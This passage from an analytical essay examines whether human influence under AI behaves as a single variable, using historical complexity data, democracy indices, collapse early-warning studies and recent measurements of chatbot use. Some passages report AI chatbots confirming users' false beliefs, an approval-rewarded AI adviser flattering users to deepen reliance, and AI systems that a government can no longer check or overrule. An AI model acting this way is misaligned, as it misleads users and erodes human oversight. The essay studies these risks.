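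None of these models includes wages, votes or laws, so none has the coupling between sectors that a collective mode of human influence would need. The table therefore covers single variables for skill, knowledge or choice. "Derived" means the equations start with several variables and one of them comes to govern the rest.

| Model | Number of variables | Type of change | Single variable assumed or derived |
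| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues | 2: capability and delegation | Two stable states; the autonomous one loses stability at K = 1; steep decline near 0.85 in a simulation | Derived close to K = 1, although one number for all skills is assumed |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | 2 slow (reasoning and knowledge), 1 fast (machine ability) | Smooth change, fold or oscillation, depending on what AI weakens | Derived at the fold; the oscillation needs two |
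| Battu | 1: adaptive capacity | Fold if returns to exploration are increasing | Assumed |
| Wu and colleagues | 3: human cognition, data quality and AI capability | Smooth decline; the printed equations contain no bifurcation | Neither |
| Ma and colleagues | 1: the average of many two-valued units | Folds and other thresholds, depending on feedback and randomness | Assumed, by connecting every unit to every other |

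## Comparative and historical data on whole societies

The models of growing dependence on AI follow skill or knowledge, but archaeologists, historians and political scientists have data on whole societies. Some datasets describe many features of hundreds of societies, so they can show whether those features vary together. Others follow one quantity up to an upheaval, so they can show whether it recovered from disturbances more slowly beforehand. Evidence for an order parameter would require several variables measured often enough to track their recovery, and the best-known studies have either many variables or frequent measurements, but not both.

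### One dimension of social complexity

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) analysed 414 societies from the last 10,000 years, ranging from independent villages to empires. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each: one where centralized states appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. For each area they listed the society that occupied it at every century mark, usually up to 1800 or 1900. Research assistants, guided by specialists, then coded 51 variables for each society in a database named Seshat.

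The researchers combined these variables into nine characteristics. Population, territory, the size of the largest city and the number of levels of hierarchy describe a society's scale. The others are government (for instance, whether the society had professional soldiers, judges and bureaucrats), infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, specialized texts such as histories and works of philosophy, and money.

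The researchers expected two dimensions, one for size and hierarchy and one for everything else. Instead, a single principal component captured 77.2% of the variation in the nine characteristics. If the characteristics were unrelated, each component would capture about 11%. If every pair were equally correlated, capturing 77% would require a correlation of about 0.74. The actual correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88.

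The pattern also held across continents. Turchin and colleagues set aside each world region in turn, fitted equations to the rest, and used them to predict each characteristic of the societies in the missing region from the other eight characteristics. On their measure of accuracy, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Across all regions, accuracy ranged from 0.53 for government and money to 0.84 for population. Median accuracy was 0.91 in North America but 0.08 in Southeast Asia, though half of the regions had eleven or fewer societies to predict.

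Societies with large populations nearly always had hierarchies, records and officials too. This pattern describes differences between societies, whereas a collective mode concerns what happens inside one society after a disturbance. Characteristics can be strongly correlated across societies even if no collective mode links them within a society. Suppose two characteristics differ between societies with a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.95, and each also fluctuates within a society with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other. The first principal component then captures 96% of all the variation, yet a shock to one characteristic never affects the other.

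The Seshat data contain some hints about change within societies, and these count against a collective mode in which everything declines together. Italy had writing, texts and coins before Rome expanded, and Turchin and colleagues point out that it kept them after Rome fell. They suggest that such features often survive when a society shrinks, and that this helps it grow back to its former size. If so, writing and money would be slow variables, and size would be a faster one that adjusts to them. This is a little like slaving, but nobody has measured how long the adjustment takes, and data with one observation per century would not show a recovery that took fifty years.

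The series also follow places instead of societies. If an empire collapses and a large neighbour takes over its territory before the next century mark, the recorded complexity of that area hardly changes. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that this hides some large declines.

Competition between societies could also produce the correlations. The data show a tendency towards greater complexity, which Turchin and colleagues consider consistent with the idea that warfare favoured large, well-organized societies. If empires with big armies but no record-keeping tended to lose their wars, the survivors would have matching sets of features, even if growth in the army did nothing to improve record-keeping within any one empire. Selection, like a common driver, can therefore produce a strong first component without a collective mode.

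Anthropologists have long been suspicious of single scales. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* describes Elman Service's 1962 sequence of bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states, which critics attacked for forcing very diverse societies into four classes. A similar complaint applies to Seshat, since the result depends on which variables are included. Turchin and colleagues mention the Aranda of Australia, whose intricate rules about who can marry whom are not captured by the nine characteristics. They answer the charge of bias by arguing that variables tailored to one cultural tradition would have correlated poorly elsewhere. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us what would happen with different kinds of variables. There are also few independent checks. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and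 six of them use Seshat.

### When scale and information take turns

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the same data, which by their count contain 285 distinct societies and 414 observations. They were more interested in the order in which each society passed through its states. They accept the principal component but call the question it answers "essentially ahistorical", because the calculation ignores that order.

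To see the path, they added the next component, which captures only 6% of the variation. It is easiest to think of it as a balance between scale and information processing. Each loading below is the correlation between a characteristic and a component:

| Characteristic | Complexity (77% of variation) | Balance (6% of variation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Territory | 0.85 | −0.35 |
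| Largest city | 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Writing and records | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Specialized texts | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Money | 0.80 | 0.28 |

A society's balance falls when the society grows faster than its writing and money develop, and rises when they catch up. On average, as complexity increases, the balance falls, then rises, then falls again. Shin and colleagues interpret this as societies growing until they are too large for their methods of handling information (the Scale Threshold), then mostly improving those methods until they pass an Information Threshold, after which they can grow again. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BC.

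The Kansai region of Japan shows how quickly a society could develop. Around AD 400 it was just short of the Information Threshold. By 600 it had a national treasury, a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's, and a formal code of law. Its dominant clan also controlled a much larger area.

A meaningful extra component does not quite refute the idea of one dimension. Shin and colleagues illustrate their method with points on a wavy line, where x = t and y = sin(2t). The main component explains 98% of the variance and misses the wave entirely, yet a single hidden variable, t, determines both x and y. The centre manifold theorem likewise allows the other variables to follow the slow one along a curve, since it only requires that v = V(u). The wave does rule out a collective mode with fixed proportions over the whole range from village to empire, but proportions could still be roughly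 fixed near any point on the curve.

Individual societies fit the curve less well than the average does. Cuzco under the Incas had a complexity score of 0.02 in AD 1500, slightly past the Information Threshold, but a balance of −2.26, because it was large and had neither writing nor money of the usual kind. Most American societies in the sample never reached the Scale Threshold. Anyone who inferred Cuzco's records from its complexity score alone would have been badly wrong. One number is too few to describe such cases, although Shin and colleagues caution that the sample omits important American societies such as the Maya and the Aztecs.

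Shin and colleagues found both thresholds mainly by inspecting graphs, and describe them as "elastic and porous frontiers" between zones with different constraints. Neither is a tipping point in the sense of a fold. The sudden large increases in complexity that Turchin and colleagues found between long periods of little change are better candidates. The complexity scores also form two clusters, one low and one high, as expected if societies jumped between two stable states. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) also found two broad types, with five subtypes, among 271 past societies in a dataset derived from Seshat.

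Shin and colleagues concluded that the clusters were probably an artifact. Records for different areas begin at different dates and levels of complexity. Pooling many short histories with different starting points can produce two peaks even if nothing holds societies at either peak. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer stable states from a histogram, whether of ancient empires or of countries' scores on an index of human influence.

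Shin and colleagues also suggest that some societies may have collapsed because their scale had outgrown their ability to handle information, but they say Seshat is still too small to test this. If they are right, the quantity to watch before a collapse would be the balance between scale and information handling rather than the complexity score, even though that balance accounts for only 6% of the variation between societies. A component's share of the variance measures how much societies differ along it, not whether they can lose their stability along it.

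### Complexity is not influence

Even if complexity were a perfect order parameter, it would not measure human influence. Turchin and colleagues interpret their component as a measure of the roles, institutions and technologies that let large numbers of people act as a political unit. None of the nine characteristics measures who decides what the unit does. A despotism and a republic that matched on all nine, including city size, number of officials and coinage, would get the same score.

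The researchers know this. They describe a range from autocratic power, where a few people try to control the sources of power, to collective power, which many sectors of society share. In 2018 they were still collecting data to test whether autocratic power was more common in chiefdoms and early states, with institutions that restrained rulers coming later. If so, popular influence would first fall and then rise as complexity increased, and two societies with very different levels of complexity could have the same amount of popular influence.

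Gradual disempowerment would be an even clearer case. A state that handed its administration to AI systems could keep more records, manage more territory and run a more elaborate economy than any before it. Its complexity would rise while its citizens lost control. The tight correlations in Seshat also come from a world in which every army and tax office needed people. Data from 1900 and earlier can't show whether those correlations would hold if armies and tax offices no longer needed them.

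### Dimensions of democracy

Measures of democracy are the closest established measures of popular influence, although they mostly cover the state and include little about the economy or culture. The political scientist Robert Dahl distinguished two sides of representative government. Contestation is how far people can oppose the government and compete for office. Inclusiveness is how much of the population may take part, above all by voting.

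Coppedge, Alvarez and Maldonado (2008), in *Contestation and Inclusiveness, 1950-2000*, calculated principal components from 13 to 15 common indicators of democracy for most of the world's countries. Two components captured 75% of the variation, and the researchers argue that these components measure Dahl's two dimensions of democracy, contestation and inclusiveness. One component captured about as much of the variation in the nine characteristics of complexity, but the percentages aren't strictly comparable because they depend on how many indicators are used and how similar they are.

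Skaaning and Hudson (2026), in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*, observe that many countries today let all adults vote but allow little real competition, whereas historically many had fierce competition among the few who could vote. Neither contestation nor participation reliably predicted the other. *A Short History of Contestation and Participation* adds that the two concepts overlap in substance, which affects how many dimensions researchers conclude there are. A free press, for instance, helps both opposition parties and ordinary people who want to take part, so it could reasonably count toward either.

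International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, combines 155 indicators for 174 countries between 1975 and 2025 into 30 indices, grouped under representation, rights, the rule of law and participation. According to Skaaning and Hudson, it deliberately publishes no overall score, partly because it thinks countries can realize popular control and political equality through many different institutions. Separate scores also help governments and campaigners see which problems to work on. Skaaning and Hudson advise users not to merge the four categories, because doing so would need careful theoretical reflection.

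These reasons concern the meaning of democracy and the usefulness of the numbers. They are not evidence that the parts of democracy have separate dynamics. In fact, many parts correlate strongly. Skaaning and Hudson report Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a group of indices varies together, with 1 as the maximum. From alpha and the number of indices one can work out the approximate average correlation between them:

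| Group | Number of indices | Cronbach's alpha | Implied average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contestation (elections, parties, parliament, local government) | 5 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Rule of law | 4 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Rights | 4 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Participation | 3 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Features of institutions seem to be fairly closely correlated. Countries with independent courts tend to have low corruption and predictable officials. Forms of participation are less closely correlated, mainly because voter turnout is only weakly associated with civil society activity. Human influence depends on what people do as well as on what institutions allow them to do, and voter turnout could collapse while institutions stay intact, or the reverse.

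Some of this consistency comes from the method. Skaaning and Hudson generally left out indicators that fitted poorly with the rest of their group, including some measures of civil conflict that were "somewhat out of sync". This makes the index a poor test of whether everything moves together, though it is a sensible way to build an index, because an indicator that fits poorly may measure something else. Many of the indicators also come from one survey of country experts, V-Dem, and an expert who thinks badly of a government may mark it down on several questions.

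There is still a good case for single indices. If several indicators reflect one underlying cause, their errors partly cancel, so the combined score is more accurate than any indicator alone. Skaaning and Hudson call this a reflective index and contrast it with a formative one, whose components define the concept and need not correlate. They note that when the components correlate very strongly, the rule for combining them matters less. Judging whether democracy is advancing or declining overall also requires weighing gains against losses, and a published formula at least opens the weights to criticism.

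When the components differ, the result depends on the formula used to combine them. International IDEA multiplies contestation by suffrage to score representation. A country with full suffrage and a contestation score of 0.2 therefore gets 0.2, as does a country with full contestation and a suffrage score of 0.2. An average would give both 0.6. In the multiplied index, losing 0.1 in contestation lowers the first country's score by 0.1 but the second's by only 0.02, so countries with the same score can have quite different prospects.

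AI could separate components that have gone together until now. International IDEA's index of rights includes basic welfare, measured by infant mortality, life expectancy, food supply and schooling, among other things. Welfare and civil liberties have correlated well enough to share an index. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay healthy and well fed while they lose power, so gains in welfare would hide losses in the rest of the index. Skaaning and Hudson also warn that some indicators with a formal focus miss cases in which unelected groups restrict what elected officials can do. An elected government that could no longer check or overrule its AI systems would be similarly constrained and might still score well on such indicators.

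### Slowing before Neolithic collapses

Data on many features at once can't show whether societies slowed down before an upheaval. Researchers need a long time series from before a collapse to see that, and archaeologists have tried to construct some.

*Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) reports on a study by Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan of nine regions of Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, where farming brought rapid population growth and then instability and collapse. In seven of the nine, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse, as expected if recovery was slowing.

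There are no censuses of Neolithic farmers, so the researchers had to estimate population indirectly. Archaeologists date charcoal, bones and seeds by the radioactive carbon that remains in them. Because more people leave more remains, a period with many dated samples probably had a larger population. Each date is uncertain, so researchers spread it over the years the sample could come from, then add up the results for all samples.

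This spreading is a problem for the study of slow recovery because it makes neighbouring years look alike. If a population's fluctuations were random and independent from year to year, and each date was off by about 50 years, values 50 years apart in the reconstructed series would still correlate at about 0.78. The level of autocorrelation is therefore almost meaningless. Only a change in it could be informative, but a change can also occur because dates are less precise in some centuries, depending on how much radioactive carbon the atmosphere contained at the time.

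*Radiocarbon dating uncertainty and the reliability of the PEWMA method* (Carleton, Campbell and Collard, 2018) points out that statistical methods for time series assume precise dates, which radiocarbon often does not provide. *Sum things are not what they seem* (Carleton and Groucutt) argues that aggregated radiocarbon dates have critical problems as a record of past events. Downey and colleagues anticipated such objections. They simulated the effects of biased sampling, decay of old remains, atmospheric changes and calibration errors, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the pattern. The simulations make the result more credible, but I'd still trust a series with exact dates more.

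It is also hard to say how surprising seven out of nine is. If each region had an even chance of showing the pattern by accident, seven or more would show it about 9% of the time. If autocorrelation and variance each had an independent, even chance of rising, both would rise in a quarter of regions, and the chance of seven or more would be about 0.1%. Neighbouring regions shared climate and farming practices, so the nine regions may amount to fewer than nine independent cases.

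Downey and colleagues also looked for warning signals first and then checked whether a collapse followed, and reportedly found the signals remarkably accurate. But all nine regions eventually collapsed, so any signal that appeared in them would have been followed by a collapse. Measuring false alarms requires regions that didn't collapse.

The lead times varied widely. IFLScience reports that warning signs appeared in the Paris Basin 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, before a sudden population bust 6,225 years ago. The lead times were therefore 575 and 75 years.

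### Felled trees in Pueblo societies

The outermost ring of a well-preserved wooden beam shows the exact year people cut down the tree, so beams give much better dates than charcoal scattered over a settlement. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) counts these dates for every year between about AD 500 and 1300 in what is now the southwestern United States. Building came in bursts that ended in sharp declines. At about the same times, communities broke up and people changed how they built houses, made pottery and arranged their villages.

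The study covers five of these transformations. For each, the researchers removed the slow trend from the tree counts and calculated autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually 60 years long. Both measures rose before four of the five transformations. To check whether chance could explain the trends in autocorrelation, the researchers generated 1,000 random series for each period with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. The probability of chance producing such trends across all periods together was 0.38%.

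The exception was the last and most famous transformation, when the whole farming population left the Four Corners region in the late 13th century. Here the signals were erratic. Scheffer and colleagues think this upheaval may have had more to do with outside forces, such as a severe climatic downturn and perhaps pressure from other groups. If so, the collapse with the largest consequences came without warning. The series is also short, however, so noise could have hidden a trend.

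Climate doesn't explain the other transformations well. The researchers reconstructed how much of the area was suitable for growing maize in each year. Bad spells occurred in every period, often without a collapse, and some that preceded a collapse were milder than earlier ones people had survived. This fits the idea that societies had become too fragile to absorb shocks they could once have withstood.

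Yet the growth in building could have produced both signals by itself. The researchers looked for slowing in periods when construction was increasing, and their data are counts, which fluctuate by chance. Suppose that actual building varied by 20% around its trend, with a constant year-to-year correlation of 0.6, so that nothing slowed down. With an average of 10 surviving beams per year, chance would account for most of the variation in the counts, which would have a standard deviation of 3.7 and an autocorrelation of 0.17. With 40 beams per year, the standard deviation would be 10.2 and the autocorrelation 0.37. The random series used for comparison would not reproduce this effect, because their noise stays constant. One could test for it by randomly discarding beams from the later years until every year had about as many as the early ones.

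The autocorrelation was also sometimes negative at the start of a period, because years of heavy and light felling tended to alternate. A heavily damped system, like a ball in a valley full of syrup, can't do this because it never overshoots. Part of the rise in autocorrelation may therefore reflect the end of this two-year rhythm. Scheffer and colleagues got much the same results after smoothing the rhythm away with a two-year average, so its end probably isn't the whole explanation.

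Selection affects the Pueblo study too. The researchers chose the date of each collapse by looking at the graph. They also divided the last period in two after a sharp drop in building around 1217, although archaeologists treat it as one. They excluded data from the collapses themselves, which avoids one obvious way of creating a false signal, and their results held for a broad range of window lengths. But they examined only periods that ended in transformation, so we can't use their data, like those from Neolithic Europe, to estimate how often such signals appear without a transformation following.

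*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) examines two transformations in the same region, only one of which was a critical transition. The variance of settlement sizes rose before both, which agrees with Kefi's point that such signals don't necessarily mean a jump is coming.

### What one series can show

If Pueblo societies really did slow down, that would be evidence of a slow variable somewhere in the society, but not of a single order parameter, because tree felling is only one series. Religion, trade and marriage might have followed the same slow pattern or might have recovered from every shock as quickly as ever. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model in which people tend to adopt their peers' attitude to the status quo. Like Weidlich and Haag's model of opinion, it has one variable from the start, and the step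 from attitudes to felled trees is a conjecture.

Unlike a population curve, the Pueblo record shows many aspects of life changing together at the end of each period. So many changed that archaeologists could tell the periods apart by their pottery and architecture before they had any absolute dates. There is also independent evidence that violence increased towards the end of three periods, and in one area it peaked after wealth inequality did. This looks more like a society-wide transition than anything in Seshat does. But archaeologists drew the boundaries where many things changed at once, so finding many changes there is not surprising. A fairer test would be to date changes in pottery, houses and settlement separately and count how often one changed alone.

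### Testing for slowing in democracies

The breakdown of a democracy resembles a loss of human influence more than the end of a pottery style does, and data on democracies cover many institutions in many countries. A test for slowing could use International IDEA's yearly scores, but only with some care.

A single country has too few observations to show whether its recovery slowed before a breakdown. Its record from 1975 to 2025 contains 51 scores, which gives two periods of about 25 years to compare. If autocorrelation rose from 0.5 to 0.7, recovery would take about twice as long. But the standard error of the difference between the two periods would be about 0.22, too large to distinguish the rise from noise. With 40 breakdowns in independent countries, the standard error of the average would shrink to about 0.04, and the rise would be easy to detect. Researchers could therefore learn whether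 democracies typically recover more slowly before they break down, but still be unable to warn any particular country. They would also need a comparison group of democracies that survived, which the archaeological studies lack.

A test of slowing depends on early-warning signals in small, short-term fluctuations of the scores, but Skaaning and Hudson advise caution about short-term fluctuations, especially recent ones. When few experts rate a country, a change of experts can move its score more than any real event does. Since 2013, this has tended to lower some scores in North America and in northern and western Europe for purely methodological reasons. Scores also can't exceed 1, so a country near the maximum has little room to fluctuate. Its variance may therefore grow as soon as its score declines, whether or not it recovers more slowly.

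The main advantage of such data is that they measure each institution separately. When a government packs the courts, the score for judicial independence should fall at once. Researchers could then check whether the scores for press freedom and local elections fall over the next few years, and whether all three recover together after a change of government. A single index would show the same drop whether one institution had declined a lot or all of them a little. Even with separate scores, experts who have read about the courts may lower their ratings of other institutions too, which would look like coupling between institutions. Turnout is less prone to this problem because it comes from counting votes, but it is also one of the measures most weakly correlated with the rest.

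## Measurements of AI use and human agency today

The archaeological and political data describe societies in which every official, author and worker was a person. Researchers have recently begun to measure what individuals hand over to AI systems, and companies have published figures on AI in particular industries. Most of these data cover short periods, and many measure AI use rather than human influence, but they give a first idea of whether different forms of influence are changing together.

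### What individuals hand over

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for each problem:

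- Reality distortion potential: the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to that partner.

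An AI model rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer at this level, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounts for roughly 40% of use.

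Of the three kinds of distortion, reality distortion usually escalated during a conversation, while delegation of judgments and actions mostly stayed at the same level. Users looked for confirmation of a belief, the AI gave it, and they built further beliefs on it. Users who had visibly adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than average, but users who regretted an action they had left to the AI gave one much less often. A company that trained its models on such ratings might therefore encourage false beliefs while discouraging regretted actions.

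Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had given feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually been harmed increased in the summer and then declined. People also talked more about risky topics, but the rates rose within those topics too, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase.

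The increase in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential might come from a change in who gives feedback. Suppose 3 of every 100 ratings concern such conversations and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models halve the number of complaints, 75 ratings remain, and the same 3 conversations make up 4% of them. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and also think users may have become more willing to disclose personal problems. They don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

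Even a real increase would not be a loss of influence over society, because people can understand their situation and act on their values while having no say in how the economy or the state develops. Sharma and colleagues don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so replacing navigation by the stars with GPS doesn't count. Their measure could therefore stay flat while skill declined as steeply as in the models of growing dependence. They do suggest one link to the wider thesis, which is that teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produce no longer reflects their members' values.

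Users often feel that AI gives them more control. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Several of the researchers work at Google. Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. They said they got more done, thought more clearly, and handled their emotions and relationships better. They reported fewer gains in dealing with large systems and institutions, and one German participant felt powerless over what AI would do to society: "I can't stop it."

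Some participants also worried about losing abilities, and one had caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. People whose lives were unstable reported the largest gains and used AI in more sensitive areas. These results describe feelings, which Beacock and colleagues warn may not translate into lasting capability or real power. The study had 51 participants, all of them daily users, so it can't show how common any of this is. But it suggests that people can gain control over their own affairs without feeling more influence over society, so the two should be measured on separate scales.

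### Six ways an AI system can support agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested AI models instead of their users. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting on their environment, and chose six behaviours of AI assistants that support it. For each behaviour, one AI model wrote 500 queries from imaginary users, and another scored the replies of 25 models from 0 to 100. Two of Anthropic's models have the same average score but very different profiles:

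| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects a harmless but odd value, such as a love of palindromes | 15.9 | 23.3 |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 28.9 | 51.5 |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 60.6 | 68.4 |
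| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 38.6 | 26.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or close friend | 93.5 | 51.9 |
| Average | | 42.2 | 42.2 |

Models that do well on one behaviour don't reliably do well on the others. Calculated from the published scores of the 25 models, the correlation between asking clarifying questions and correcting misinformation is 0.85, while the correlation between avoiding value manipulation and maintaining social boundaries is −0.65. The average over all fifteen pairs of behaviours is about 0.09. The first two principal components capture about 39% and 34% of the variation, whereas a single component captured 77% of the variation in the nine characteristics of past societies.

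The behaviours have also moved in opposite directions over time, and most of this movement doesn't show in the average. Anthropic's Claude 3 models almost never asked clarifying questions, but Claude 4.1 Opus scored 62 on this. Scores for maintaining social boundaries rose to around 90 with the Claude 3.5 models, then fell to between 12 and 24 with the Claude 4 models.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested nine models from 2026 with two instructions, one to support the user's autonomy and the other to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary caveats. Every model scored higher on average with the autonomy instruction. But the difference was 30 points for deferring important decisions and only 3 for correcting misinformation, and some models scored lower on individual behaviours. A single instruction shifts several behaviours at once, by amounts that depend on the model. This resembles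 a common driver more than a collective mode, in which the behaviours would change in fixed proportions.

The analogy is limited because a model's behaviour doesn't recover from a disturbance as a society might, and its developers can change one behaviour separately from the others. The correlations therefore describe how companies have trained their models, and many of the 25 models share a developer. People disagree even about what counts as support for agency. When 468 people rated some of the same replies, a rater's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

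### Single numbers for human power

Some researchers nevertheless want to measure human agency with one number. The risk analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, and it keeps the present level of agency separate from the probability of avoiding its permanent loss. It notes that similar losses may be temporary in one society and permanent in another, depending on what means of recovery remain. If so, the present level alone can't predict how agency will change, which an order parameter would have to do.

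Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go much further and derive a measure of human power for AI systems to increase. A person's power depends on how many different goals they could achieve, whatever they happen to want. Someone who can choose between k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so each doubling of options adds one bit. If I_h is the power of person h, the power of the whole population at a given moment is

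P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

where the sum runs over all people, and ξ sets how much priority the least powerful get. Heitzig and Potham prove that this form follows from a list of requirements. One is that P must rise if power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order.

With ξ = 1, two people with eight options each have slightly more total power than a pair in which one person has four options and the other has a billion, because options beyond the first few add almost nothing under the formula. With ξ = 0.1, the unequal pair has more. The choice of ξ is a judgment about fairness, so no observation could show which value is correct.

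P can serve as a goal without being an order parameter, because a goal doesn't require a claim about how the system behaves. A central bank can aim for 2% inflation even if bread prices and rents follow their own dynamics, and an AI system could likewise aim to increase P even if people's opportunities at work, in culture and in politics were unrelated. A number could acquire dynamics of its own if powerful AI systems pursued it, much as a thermostat returns a room to a chosen temperature. Heitzig and Potham's paper is purely theoretical, and they leave empirical tests to later work.

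Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, explains why measuring power with a single number requires an assumption about how to weight different options. A rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have options that the other lacks. Without weights for those options, neither is more powerful, and a person can be said to have become less powerful only if they have lost options and gained none.

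Oberman also models one person's reliance on an AI adviser. Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round of advice it becomes

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the AI's messages encourage it. If both are 0.05, reliance settles at 50%, and after a disturbance 90% of the deviation remains one round later. If the AI flatters the user more and η rises to 0.2, reliance settles at 80%, and only 75% of a deviation remains after one round. Recovery therefore gets faster as dependence deepens, as in Wu and colleagues' model.

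The adviser can still change its behaviour abruptly. In Oberman's worked example, an AI rewarded for approval gains from building up reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds, but never in sessions of fifteen. A slightly longer memory could therefore cause a jump in reliance that no measurement of recovery would have predicted. The model assumes a single variable from the start, and Oberman acknowledges that one number compresses many kinds of compliance. The same person might follow driving directions blindly and ignore advice about money.

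### Two measures of the same music

Culture has some of the best current data, because the French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect music generated entirely by AI since January 2025. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that such music made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days in June 2026, but accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the human share of widely consumed content, and streams are closer to that measure than uploads are.

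Much of the gap is due to Deezer leaving AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which the company credits for their low share of streams. Up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, generated without real listeners so that uploaders could collect royalties. If that is still true, genuine listening to AI music may be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Listeners' taste alone might not keep the share that low, since 97% of people in a survey of 9,000 across eight countries couldn't tell two AI songs and one human-made song apart.

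Earlier figures come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), a Deezer (2025) press release from November, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The last column follows from the other two:

| Date | AI tracks per day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
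| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50% (peak days) | about 90,000 |

The human share of uploads to Deezer fell from 72% to about half in nine months, yet people seem to be uploading at least as much music as before, though the published figures are rounded and some tracks counted as human may be partly AI-made. AI music has so far added to human music instead of replacing it. Whether musicians have lost influence depends on whether listeners still find them, which is partly up to Deezer. Another service with the same uploads could have very different streams if it recommended AI tracks freely.

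### Call centers, schools and clinics

In the economy, call centers are an early test because chatbots can do much of their work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. These eight readings are not independent evidence, because each year-on-year comparison covers four quarters and overlaps with its neighbours, so a single steady decline would produce all eight.

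The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing. The industry, which includes much more than call centers, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in $40 billion. Fortune (2026) quotes Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, who suggests that AI may help by removing language barriers, making it easier for companies to hire people abroad. An earlier study found that automatic translation raised exports through eBay by 17.5%. If Harrington is right, the same technology could destroy jobs in one country and create them in another, and a global total would not show either change.

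Public authorities also differ on how much AI use to allow. Utah lets an AI system issue some prescriptions, with human oversight that loosens in stages, while New York City and Los Angeles restrict students' use of AI. Information about AI use inside governments is often anecdotal. For example, Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the British House of Commons appear to use it to help write speeches. Counting such uses would not be enough to measure human influence, since a legislator who has AI polish a speech keeps more influence than one who lets it choose the policy. Surveys of AI adoption by businesses have the same weakness, because they count a firm that uses AI to correct spelling as an adopter just as they count one that uses it to decide whom to hire.

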